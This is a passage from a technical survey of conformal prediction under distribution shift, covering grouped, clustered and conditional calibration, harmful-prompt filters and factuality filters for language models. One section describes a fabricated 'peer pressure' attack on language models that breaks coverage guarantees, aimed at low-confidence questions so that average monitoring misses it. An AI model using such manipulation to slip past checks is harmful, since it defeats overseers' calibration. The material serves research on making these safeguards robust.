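A compromise is to move each group's threshold part of the way towards the common one. Rafe and Das give the group's own threshold a weight of n(c)/(n(c) + 50), where n(c) is the size of the group, and give the common threshold the remaining weight. The group's own threshold therefore has a weight of 39 per cent in a group of 32 and 88 per cent in a group of 355. This reduces noise in small groups but adds some bias. The spread for XGBoost was 13.3 points, almost the same as with one threshold, and the sets were smaller than with fully separate thresholds. The compromise has no coverage guarantee, because the average of two thresholds does not correspond to a known rank.

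### Clustered conformal prediction

With hundreds of classes, almost every category may have too few labelled examples to set its own threshold. Ding and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With one threshold for all classes and a nominal level of 90 per cent, total coverage was 89.8 per cent, but it was 50.8 per cent for water jugs and 99.2 per cent for flamingos. Separate thresholds would correct these differences only if every class had enough labelled photographs.

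Their method, clustered conformal prediction, combines classes whose scores have similar distributions.

1. Split the calibration data at random into two parts.
2. In one part, describe each class by a short list of its score quantiles, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Group classes with similar lists, using a standard clustering algorithm. Put classes with too few examples into a separate "null" cluster.
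4. In the other part, pool the scores of all classes in a cluster and compute one threshold from them. For the null cluster, use the threshold from all the scores in this part.
5. Test each candidate answer against the threshold of its cluster.

The clusters are a taxonomy, so the method must fix them before calibration. This is why it splits the data.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 20 calibration examples each. With a separate threshold for each class, coverage within a class would have a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. Using half of the examples to group the classes into 20 equal clusters would leave 500 examples for each cluster's threshold, and the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points.

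The guarantee applies to each cluster except the null cluster, but not to each class within a cluster. If all the classes in a cluster had the same score distribution, every class would reach the nominal level. If their distributions differ by at most ε in Kolmogorov distance, coverage for a class can fall at most ε below the level guaranteed for its cluster. Clustering also weakens the protection against label shift. Changes in the frequency of whole clusters do not affect the guarantee, but coverage can fall if the harder classes within a cluster become more common.

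In experiments on four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, Ding and colleagues report that clustering classes usually gave better results, on both set size and coverage within each class, than using one threshold for all classes or a separate threshold for each.

### Classes without any calibration data

Some classes have no calibration examples, often because training used all the available ones. A separate threshold for such a class is infinite, and clustered conformal prediction falls back on the common threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) instead predicts a threshold from the model's weights.

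The last layer of an image classifier has a list of weights for each class. If a class's weights closely resemble those of many other classes, the model is likely to confuse it with them, so the class probably needs a looser threshold. Predicted class correction uses this relation between weight similarity and the threshold a class needs.

1. For each class with enough calibration examples, compute the difference between its own threshold and the common one.
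2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this difference from nine properties of the class, including the size of its weights, their distance from those of similar classes and the number of training examples.
3. Predict the difference for every class, including those without calibration data.
4. Multiply all the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen for the best results on classes with data.
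5. Add one constant to all the thresholds, so that total coverage on held-back calibration data returns to the nominal level.

The last step preserves the marginal guarantee for the classes with calibration data, provided that the held-back examples are not used in the earlier steps. The other classes have no guarantee, because the calibration set contains no evidence about their scores.

Octadion and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by deleting the calibration data of 300 classes. They measured coverage for the worst-covered of these classes and adjusted every method to the same average set size. Their method raised this coverage by 5.8 points over a common threshold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 11.0. Thresholds based on the true test labels, which no real method could use, raised it by 14.0 points. None of eight published alternatives gave a clear improvement. However,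 clustering the classes by the same nine properties raised coverage by 5.4 points, so the regression may add little.

The predictions are also too inaccurate to use in full. The best factor in step 4 was about 0.1, and the worst-class result was 58 points lower with the full predictions than with that factor. Because the average set size was fixed, raising coverage for some classes lowered it for others. In one split, 11 per cent of classes gained coverage while 43 per cent lost an average of 0.4 points.

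Classes that are also rare in the training data may benefit less than the 300 classes in this experiment. Those classes had no calibration data, but the model had learned their weights from plenty of training photographs. When the researchers altered those weights to resemble those learned for rare plant species, the gain of 5.8 points became a loss of 1.4. On iNaturalist-2018, a collection of wildlife photographs with about eight times as many classes, the method set the factor to 0 in every split, leaving the common threshold unchanged.

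A small test set can also hide an improvement. When the researchers limited the number of ImageNet test photographs, even thresholds based on the true labels showed no measurable benefit below about 35 photographs per class. The median class has three held-out photographs in the plant collection Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018. For 34 plant species with at least 75 test photographs and no calibration data, the method raised worst-class coverage by 1.9 points (confidence interval 1.0 to 2.8).

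## One guarantee for overlapping groups and a chosen family of shifts

Mondrian calibration divides the data into categories that do not overlap and sets a separate threshold for each, which protects against changes in the mix of categories. A guarantee for every input would protect against every covariate shift, because if each input has a 90 per cent chance of coverage, so does any mix of inputs. But no useful method can give this guarantee for all data distributions.

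### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

Vovk's result on guarantees for individual inputs, mentioned earlier, also has a version for numerical answers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, credit it to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method's prediction intervals cover the truth with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input, for every data distribution. Then, whatever the distribution, the intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input whose own probability is zero.

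The reason is that a finite sample gives no information about a region too small to contain any calibration examples. The true answers in that region could be anything, and the calibration data and the resulting prediction sets would be the same. Since the sets must cover the true answers in every such case, they can hardly rule anything out. A filter with such a guarantee would have to pass almost any prompt at least 90 per cent of the time, since any prompt might be harmless. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and median of the answer at a given input.

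A weaker aim is coverage of at least 1 − α in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to calibrate for an error rate of αδ. Even if all the errors fell in one group of share δ, its error rate would be only α. To guarantee 90 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of harmless traffic, a developer would calibrate at 99 per cent, which would let many more harmful prompts through. Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this.

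The developer therefore has to choose fewer groups. Restricting them to neighbourhoods, each containing all inputs within some distance of a central one, is not always enough. If an input consists of at least 2n + 1 numbers, where n is the number of labelled examples, the same negative result applies to any method whose guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. Prompt embeddings of 4,096 numbers meet this condition when there are 1,000 labelled examples.

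### Errors that average to zero

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from another way of writing coverage at every input. Give each new example an error of α if the prediction set covers the truth and −(1 − α) if it does not. At α = 0.1 these are 0.1 and −0.9, so the errors average zero exactly when coverage is 90 per cent. Coverage is 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

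E[ f(X) · (1{covered} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{covered} is 1 if the set covers the truth and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and colleagues keep this condition but require it only for the functions in a class that the user chooses.

If the class contains only constants, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for alarming-looking prompts and 0 otherwise, the condition is 90 per cent coverage within that category. The single threshold in the running example fails this condition because the average is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.04. Using one such indicator for each category of a partition gives the Mondrian guarantee, but the condition also allows categories to overlap.

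A non-negative f describes a covariate shift. Once scaled to average 1, it is the likelihood ratio of some deployment distribution, and the condition requires coverage of 1 − α under that shift. With only one such function and its multiples, this is the aim of weighted conformal prediction with known weights. **With a larger class, coverage holds under every shift in the class, and the developer doesn't need to know which one will occur.**

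The class contains all weighted sums of the chosen functions. In the running example, the shift to the system administrators' mix is 0.375 times the indicator for ordinary prompts plus 3.5 times the indicator for alarming-looking prompts. Other coefficients give every other mix.

Ten topics and five languages now require 15 indicators instead of 50 Mondrian categories. The guarantee holds for each topic and each language but not for each combination. Suppose medical and programming prompts in French and English each make up a quarter of traffic. Coverage could be 80 per cent for medical French, 100 for medical English, 100 for programming French and 80 for programming English, and still average 90 per cent for each topic and each language. If only medical prompts in French then arrived, coverage would be 80 per cent. A developer who expects this can add an indicator for that combination.

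One of the functions could be a classifier's estimate of the probability that a prompt is about computing, instead of an indicator. The class would then include shifts in which prompts become more common in proportion to that estimate, without requiring a sharp boundary between categories.

The developer still has to choose the class in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* objects that this requires precise knowledge of the shifts to expect, which developers typically lack. But an approximate choice still gives some protection, because the earlier bound for estimated weights also limits the loss of coverage when the true weights are close to some non-negative function in the class.

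### Fitting the threshold

The method replaces the constant threshold q with a function g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x), where φ₁ to φ_d are the chosen functions. It fits the coefficients by quantile regression, which estimates a quantile of the scores as a function of the input.

1. Choose the d functions before looking at the calibration scores.
2. For a new input x, pick a trial value s for its unknown score and add the pair (x, s) to the calibration data.
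3. Fit the coefficients to all n+1 examples by minimising the total "pinball" loss. A score above the threshold costs 1 − α times its distance from it, and a score below costs α times its distance.
4. Accept s if it is at or below the fitted threshold at x.
5. Use the largest accepted s as the final threshold for x, and keep every answer whose score is at or below it.

At α = 0.1, the loss for a threshold that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same distance. The constant threshold that minimizes the total loss therefore has about nine scores below it for each one above. With 20 calibration examples and the trial score, this is the 19th smallest of the 21 scores. The trial score therefore passes if it is no higher than the 19th smallest calibration score, which is the ordinary split conformal threshold.

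The proof looks at what happens when we move the fitted threshold slightly in the direction of any function f in the class.

1. Raising the threshold by a small multiple of f(x) adds α·f(x) to the loss for each score below it and removes (1 − α)·f(x) for each score above.
2. At the minimum these changes cancel. Ignoring scores that lie exactly on the threshold, the sum of f(Xᵢ) · (1{covered} − (1 − α)) over all n+1 examples is therefore zero.
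3. Now let s be the new example's true score. The fit then treats the new example like any other, so by exchangeability all n+1 terms have the same expected value.
4. Since the terms add up to zero, each has an expected value of zero, including the new example's.

Scores exactly on the threshold count as covered, which can only raise coverage when f is non-negative. Gibbs and colleagues show that, if the scores vary continuously, coverage in each overlapping group exceeds the target by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n+1 and the group's share of the data. With 15 groups and n = 5,000 calibration examples, this limit is three percentage points for a group with a 10 per cent share. For a group with a 1 per cent share it is 30 points, which has no effect if the target is 70 per cent or higher. A randomised version of the method gives exact coverage.

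Including the test example in the quantile regression matters most when the class of functions is large. Jung and colleagues had earlier fitted the same kind of regression to the calibration data alone. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage with that earlier method fell noticeably below the target when the number of functions was 5 or 10 per cent of the number of calibration examples. Coverage stayed close to the target when the test example was included.

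### What a larger class costs

Gibbs and colleagues prove that it is unnecessary to refit the regression for every trial score, which would be slow. If the method accepts one trial score, it also accepts every lower one, so a binary search finds the threshold. For a finite set of functions, a faster way is to fit one regression to the calibration data and update it for each new input. The running time depends much more on the number of functions than on the number of examples.

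The statistical drawback is harder to avoid. With n+1 or more functions, the threshold can generally match every score exactly, including any trial score, so the method keeps every possible answer.

A single badly chosen function can bring a filter to this point, because the filter's harm score depends on the prompt alone. If the harm score is itself one of the functions, the fitted threshold can equal the score of every prompt. The filter then passes everything, which makes it useless even though the coverage guarantee still holds. Functions that closely track the harm score would cause a milder version of this problem, so a developer should choose features such as topic, language or length and check how many harmful prompts the resulting filter blocks.

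For classes with infinitely many functions, Gibbs and colleagues penalise thresholds that vary too sharply between similar inputs. Coverage is no longer exact under every shift, but it can be estimated for each one from the fitted threshold. They illustrate this with data on violent crime rates, using 650 communities for calibration and a coverage target of 90 per cent. They left four functions unpenalised, each equal to a racial group's share of a community's population. Over 200 random splits, coverage reached the target under the four corresponding shifts, whereas a single threshold reached it only on average. Estimated coverage was too low in older communities and too high in those with high median incomes, so a user could see in advance which shifts remained a problem.

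### Removing false claims from long answers

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applies this approach to language models. It builds on a filter by Mohri and Hashimoto that splits a response into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off. The nonconformity score of a response is the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims. Coverage is the probability that the filtered response contains no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto used one cut-off for all prompts, while Cherian and colleagues let it depend on features of the prompt and response.

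They tested the difference on short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. Here they tolerated up to three false claims, because the confidence scores identified errors poorly. They grouped people by how often their pages were viewed in January 2023, and ran 200 trials with 5,890 calibration and 2,500 test biographies. With a single cut-off, the error rate varied with the popularity of the page. The conditional method kept it close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

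The loss of claims under the guarantee was more obvious on medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from four public collections. Filtering its claims with an existing confidence score, to guarantee a 90 per cent chance that no false ones remained, kept only 24 per cent of them. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39 per cent by training a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible under the conditional method.

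Their other remedy is to vary the guarantee. For each prompt, the system estimates the level at which the filter would keep at least 70 per cent of the claims, and attaches that level to the response. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent guarantee would have required deleting nearly everything, while a 63 per cent guarantee preserved almost the whole answer. The levels mostly ranged from 50 to 85 per cent and matched the measured frequency of error-free responses over 100 random splits. The user therefore gets a usable answer and an accurate probability that it contains no errors, but that probability may be little more than 50 per cent.

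Language models also supplied the labels. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, so the guarantee applies to the model's labels, not to whether the claims are true. Cherian and colleagues add that the theory assumes prompts come from a fixed distribution or from one shifted within the chosen class, and that other shifts need further research.

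### Hard and easy prompts

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same regression to systems that sample several answers to each prompt. A second model, the verifier, scores the answers, and the paper's method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), keeps those whose scores meet a threshold. The threshold depends on how difficult the prompt appears, which the system can estimate without labels. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the kept answers is correct.

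Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave five answers to each problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Their average verifier score measured the problem's difficulty, and the class contained a constant, this average and its square. The table shows results at a nominal level of 90 per cent. The third column gives coverage in the worst-covered of five equal groups, sorted by difficulty.

| Method | Coverage | Worst group | Answers kept |
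|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.36 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 90.1% | 86.1% | 2.22 |
| CFC | 90.3% | 86.4% | 2.23 |
| CFC, shortened sets | 90.2% | 86.4% | 1.49 |
| Best-scored answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

A single threshold covered easy problems too often and the hardest ones far too rarely. If deployment consisted only of problems like those in the worst group, coverage would be about 56 per cent with the single threshold, compared with 86 per cent for CFC. CFC's shortfall from 90 per cent may be partly noise, because the lowest of five measured values tends to fall below the true average. The guarantee also does not apply exactly to each group, because the class contains smooth functions of difficulty rather than indicators for the five groups.

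Almost all of the improvement came from letting the threshold vary with difficulty. The conformal correction added only 0.3 points in the worst group, as expected with just three functions. Ye and colleagues report a larger difference on simulated data with 10,000 calibration prompts, with worst-group coverage of 84.3 per cent for the learned threshold and 88.7 per cent for CFC. They attribute this difference to the correction, but adding one example to 10,000 should barely change a fit with a few functions, so the two fits probably differed in some other way.

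The last row of the table shows that returning only the answer that the verifier scored highest gave higher total coverage than the threshold methods and the same worst-group coverage. CFC came closer to the requested 90 per cent, but a user would have little reason to prefer it on this benchmark.

The shortened sets also lack the guarantee, because the method drops some accepted answers after applying the threshold. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, this lowered coverage to 76.2 per cent against a target of 80. The full sets reached 79.6 per cent, and they raised coverage of the worse-covered group from 65.1 per cent with one threshold to 76.3 per cent. The class used in this test separated only two groups, the hardest 7.5 per cent of questions and the rest, so the method amounted to Mondrian calibration with two categories.

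Ye and colleagues also offer a version of the guarantee meant to hold for the calibration set actually drawn. It makes the target stricter by a margin that depends on δ, the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. In the simulations they set δ to 0.9, so the guarantee may fail for up to nine calibration draws in ten.

No threshold can help when every sampled answer is wrong. In a test on image captions with two candidates per image, keeping both gave 97.75 per cent coverage, so no method could reach a 99 per cent target. The formal guarantee leaves out this case because it equates a score below the threshold with a correct answer in the set. If hard prompts become more common in deployment, prompts without any correct candidate probably will too, and covering them would take more samples or a better model.

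## Shifts that reweighting and categories cannot repair

Every repair so far assumes that something stays the same between calibration and deployment, such as the relation between input and answer or the distribution of scores within each category. Under conditional shift, both can change. A developer without deployment labels must then either accept a much looser threshold or rely on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the data.

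### Two worlds with the same prompts

Suppose 80 per cent of the prompts in a filter's unlabelled deployment log are ordinary, with harm scores below 0.6. The other 20 per cent are questions about picking locks, with scores above 0.8.

In the first world, a new usage policy counts the lock-picking questions as harmful, so only the ordinary prompts are harmless, and a threshold of 0.6 passes all of them. In the second world, the policy counts lock-picking questions as harmless, and they make up a fifth of harmless traffic. Even if the filter passes every ordinary prompt, it must also pass at least half of the lock-picking questions to reach 90 per cent coverage.

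The prompts, their scores and the old calibration labels are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only this information passes the same share of lock-picking questions in both. If that share is below half, coverage falls short in the second world, and if it is half or more, the filter lets through at least half of the harmful prompts in the first. A longer log would not help, because it would also look the same in both worlds.

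Weighted conformal prediction avoids the dilemma only by assuming that the old labels still apply. If the old policy counted lock-picking questions as harmful, the harmless calibration prompts include none of them, and coverage in the second world is at most 80 per cent.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument for prediction sets that must cover every class. They allow unlimited labelled calibration data and unlimited unlabelled deployment inputs, fix the score, and place no restriction on how answers relate to inputs in deployment.

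A group of inputs may score badly for some class. In one scenario, none of them belong to the class. In another, they all do and make up a share θ of the class, where θ is larger than α. A method that is valid in both scenarios must include the class for at least (θ − α)/θ of these inputs, and in the first scenario all these inclusions are useless. With θ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the fraction is one half, as in the filter example. If the group makes up a fifth of all inputs and, in the second scenario, half of the class, the fraction is 80 per cent, which adds 0.16 useless answers to the average prediction set in the first scenario. Choosing the sets at random does not avoid these useless inclusions.

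The same problem affects estimates of accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled deployment inputs determine a model's accuracy only if those inputs and the original data are consistent with just one relation between input and answer. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift leaves only one relation, but the two assumptions can lead to different ones. Suppose 10 per cent of a clinic's patients used to be ill, and 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones had a fever. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 17 to 45 per cent. The clinic's temperature records are consistent both with label shift, under which half of the patients are now ill, and with covariate shift, under which only about 22 per cent are.

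Inputs that never occur in the calibration data cause the same difficulty, as *Certify or Refuse* (2026) shows for systems that may decline to answer. Suppose 30 per cent of deployment inputs are unfamiliar in this way, and the system must answer at least 80 per cent of all inputs. At least an eighth of its answers then concern unfamiliar inputs, and all of those answers could be wrong. A valid procedure must therefore almost always refuse to certify an error rate below 10 per cent, however much calibration data or unlabelled deployment data it has.

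### How many labels are enough

Labelled deployment examples remove the ambiguity. A system that keeps receiving labels can adjust its threshold as it runs, but Han and colleagues study a single labelled batch, which they call an audit. For each of K classes, their procedure sets the threshold at a score high enough that coverage falls below 1 − α with probability at most δ/(2K). All K thresholds are then valid together with probability at least 1 − δ.

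With m labels for a class, even the highest score is too low to serve as the threshold with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so a finite threshold requires (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K). For 60 classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means at least 74 labels per class, compared with nine for ordinary Mondrian calibration. Ten times as many classes would raise the minimum only to 96. A filter with one threshold for harmless prompts would need at least 36 labels.

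A finite threshold may still be much looser than necessary. Keeping every class's excess coverage below η requires a number of audit labels per class proportional to log(K/δ)/η². For the 60 classes and a limit of five percentage points, a normal approximation gives about 1,200 labels per class, or 72,000 in total. Halving the limit requires about four times as many labels.

Han and colleagues prove that, at a fixed confidence level, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance and uses one threshold per class. In their proof, they pair the classes, and a hidden coin flip decides which class in each pair has slightly higher scores. Setting every threshold accurately requires working out every flip. The more pairs there are, the more labels each pair needs to keep the overall chance of a mistake low, which accounts for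 the logarithm of K.

Rare classes require more labelling when the examples come from ordinary traffic. If a class makes up one input in a thousand, collecting 74 examples of it takes about 74,000 labels. In a simulation with 345 classes whose frequencies differed by up to a factor of ten, each class needed 91 examples, and labelling enough inputs to average 91 per class still left 59 per cent of thresholds infinite.

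Labels from the original data are sometimes good enough for calibration. Han and colleagues used that data to set a single threshold and, for comparison, separate thresholds for each class, both at a nominal level of 90 per cent. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the single threshold first, then the figure for the separate thresholds.

| Change between calibration and deployment | Coverage | Coverage of the weakest tenth of classes | Average set size |
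|---|---|---|---|
| Action recognition, new people | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Action recognition, different dataset and sensor | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Clip art to real images, 65 classes | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to real images, 345 classes | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

Separate thresholds helped in the first and third cases, made almost no difference in the second, and did harm in the fourth. The source thresholds alone did not show in advance which of these would happen.

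*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses deployment labels to train a second model that predicts where the classifier is likely to fail. In the first case, Mondrian thresholds set on deployment labels began to outperform those set on the original data at about 42 labels per class. The audit gave a stronger guarantee, but its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary Mondrian calibration on the same labels with 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149.

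### Language models under peer pressure

A threshold can fail even when the questions and their correct answers stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then repeated the questions after a fabricated conversation in which six "peers" all gave the same wrong answer.

The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two question sets, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The nonconformity score was one minus the probability of an option. With one threshold for all four models and a nominal level of 90 per cent, coverage was 90.0 per cent when the models answered alone and 73.9 per cent when their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. It rose to about 94 per cent when the peers disagreed or were all correct.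 In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8 per cent when the peers were unanimously wrong.

The proof of conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires the same function to score every example, and the conversation changes that function. In one run, the conversation removed the correct answer from the prediction set in 19.8 per cent of cases and added it in 3.2 per cent, a net loss in coverage of 16.6 percentage points.

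Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities into a single predictor. Its coverage fell from 90.1 to 75.7 per cent overall, but the loss was much greater among questions whose correct answers had only just been inside the threshold. In the tenth closest to it, which they call the targeted band, coverage fell from 87.3 to 47.4 per cent. Some extra loss is expected there because these scores had the least room to rise. The band contains only about 30 of the 300 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a loss of 40 points.

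An attacker needs the correct answers to identify this exact band, but can do almost as much damage without them. When Hu and Su applied pressure only to the 10 per cent of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage of those questions fell from 92.2 to 51.9 per cent. Overall coverage fell much less, from 90.1 to 86.0 per cent, so a developer monitoring the average could easily miss the attack.

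The error can also lead a system to act on a wrong answer, because some systems act when the prediction set contains a single answer and ask a human otherwise. Among questions where the peers changed the combined predictor's first choice from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer in 12.1 per cent of cases. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71.4 per cent.

Hu and Su tried several repairs:

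Weighting changes nothing if the input is only the question, because the questions are the same in calibration and deployment, so every weight is 1. Treating the conversation as part of the input makes the problem a covariate shift, but the calibration data contain no such conversations, so the likelihood ratio is undefined. Hu and Su add that an attacker could change the conversation after the developer has estimated the ratio.

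Setting a separate threshold for each model shows more fairly which models are vulnerable, but at α = 0.10 three of the four still fall well short of the target coverage.

| Model | Coverage under pressure, shared threshold | Coverage under pressure, own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 90% |

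Llama had seemed immune because the shared threshold was too loose for it. The other models gave some correct answers almost no probability, so the shared threshold kept any option with a probability of at least 0.04 per cent. Llama's own threshold was about 1.3 per cent.

At α = 0.05, where the target coverage is 95 per cent, separate thresholds raised coverage to about 90 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 88 per cent for Mistral. Hu and Su say this largely rescues the two models, but their coverage is still about five and seven points below the target.

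**A stricter nominal level** reduces the loss by making the sets larger. With the shared threshold, the gap fell from 16.1 points at a nominal 90 per cent to 8.6 points at 95 per cent, and disappeared at 99 per cent, where the sets contained nearly every option. For the combined predictor, moving from 90 to 95 per cent increased the average set under pressure from 2.44 to 3.31 of the four options, but coverage in the corresponding band was still 21 points below its target.

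Calibrating under pressure restored total coverage to 90.0 per cent and coverage in the targeted band to 83.9 per cent. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 options, and the system acted without a human on only 3.6 per cent of questions. Hu and Su compare this with 44.6 per cent without pressure, but the like-for-like comparison is with the old threshold under pressure, which gave 9.2 per cent. They also object that a developer would have to know in advance which questions an attacker will target. Calibrating on simulated conversations for all questions might avoid this, but they leave that for future work.

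A developer can at least test for this weakness before deployment. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally confident when they answered alone, but seeing peers' wrong answers lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen. Across six models, those that changed their answers most often under pressure tended to have the lowest coverage, while confidence and accuracy without pressure predicted coverage poorly. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show how large the effect is in today's leading systems.

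### Image classes that lose all their coverage

Average coverage can also hide a severe failure even when there is no attacker. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of image-text models that classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They set the thresholds on 25,000 ImageNet photographs at a nominal level of 90 per cent, then tested the models on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes.

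Overall coverage was about 86 per cent for all three families, but the worst class had 0 per cent. Between 10 and 12 per cent of classes had coverage below 70 per cent. If every class truly had 90 per cent coverage, sampling noise would put almost no classes below 70 per cent.

Separate thresholds for each class raised worst-class coverage for CLIP-family models from about 20 per cent to just over 50 per cent on photographs, but did not help on drawings. The thresholds learned from photographs were barely correlated with those needed for drawings (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20), and about 55 per cent of classes needed a looser threshold on drawings than on photographs.

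The table shows CLIP's results on the drawings. Conf-OT is an existing method that uses unlabelled deployment images to adjust the scores so that the predicted mix of classes matches the calibration mix.

| Method | Deployment data required | Coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One per class, set on photographs | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
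| Clustered conformal prediction | none | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | unlabelled drawings | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One per class, set on drawings | labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Using the model's own guesses as labels for the drawings reduced total coverage to between 61 and 71 per cent. The guesses were wrong for the classes that most needed a different threshold. Raising the nominal level to 99.9 per cent increased CLIP's worst-class coverage to only 31 per cent, and the prediction sets then contained 453 classes on average.

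The 75 per cent in the last row, which Sharma and Dutta describe as still below target, is about what sampling noise alone would produce as the lowest of 1,000 measured values. Noise also helps explain why fewer labels gave worse results. With 15 labels per class, worst-class coverage was 50 to 55 per cent. Each threshold is then the highest of 15 scores, so by chance about one class in a thousand has true coverage below 63 per cent. With five or fewer labels per class, every threshold was infinite, so each prediction set contained all 1,000 classes.

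The classes that lost coverage were mostly those the model could no longer recognise. A class's coverage was closely related to the model's accuracy on drawings of that class (rank correlation about 0.7), but hardly at all to the model's accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs. Larger models were more accurate overall, but 10 to 13 per cent of classes still had coverage below 70 per cent.

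Distribution shift only partly explains low worst-class coverage. On a collection of car photographs, CLIP had 90 per cent total coverage but 18 per cent worst-class coverage without any shift, because some car models were much harder to recognise than others. Sharma and Dutta did not test weighted conformal prediction, so their audit does not show how much weights would help.

Another option that needs no labels is to abstain on difficult images. Keeping only the drawings for which CLIP's prediction set contained at most five classes left 47 per cent of them, with 88 per cent coverage. For SigLIP, 74 per cent remained, with 90 per cent coverage. Neither coverage figure carries a conformal guarantee, because the selection changes the population.

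### A threshold for the worst case

A developer who cannot describe a shift may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) set a threshold that guarantees coverage for every shift within a chosen distance of the calibration data. They show that this is an ordinary calibration threshold at a stricter level, which depends only on α and the distance. The guarantee also holds under conditional shift, because the distance is measured between score distributions, regardless of why the scores changed.

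One common measure of distance is D, half the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration data, where w is the likelihood ratio. In the running example, the weights are 0.375 for the 80 per cent of ordinary prompts and 3.5 for the 20 per cent that look alarming, so D is ½ × (0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 6.25) = 0.78. With a large calibration set, a threshold that passes a share β of harmless calibration prompts guarantees coverage of at least

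β − √(2Dβ(1 − β))

for every shift within distance D. For this to equal 90 per cent, β must be about 99.4 per cent.

**The filter therefore has to pass 99.4 per cent of harmless calibration prompts to guarantee 90 per cent coverage in deployment.** With the weighted threshold, it had to pass only 95.7 per cent. The worst-case threshold is looser because it allows for a shift that makes the highest-scoring prompts about 17 times as common, while no kind of prompt in the example becomes more than 3.5 times as common. Actual coverage on the system administrators' prompts would be at least 98 per cent, and the filter would let through more harmful prompts than necessary.

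This measure of distance cannot describe a shift to scores that never occur in calibration. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows for such shifts by letting every score move by up to ε and a share r of scores change arbitrarily. The robust threshold is the calibration quantile at level 1 − α + r, plus ε (*When Environments Shift*, 2026). With α = 0.1, r = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores plus 0.1.

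If r exceeds α, no finite threshold is guaranteed to be enough. A large ε is just as damaging when scores lie between 0 and 1. Peer pressure caused an average change of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding 0.75 to any threshold above 0.25 would raise it past the highest possible score, so every option would enter the set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which prediction sets grew steeply with the additive allowance, towards including every class. One variant produced a threshold above the highest possible score in 34 per cent of trials.

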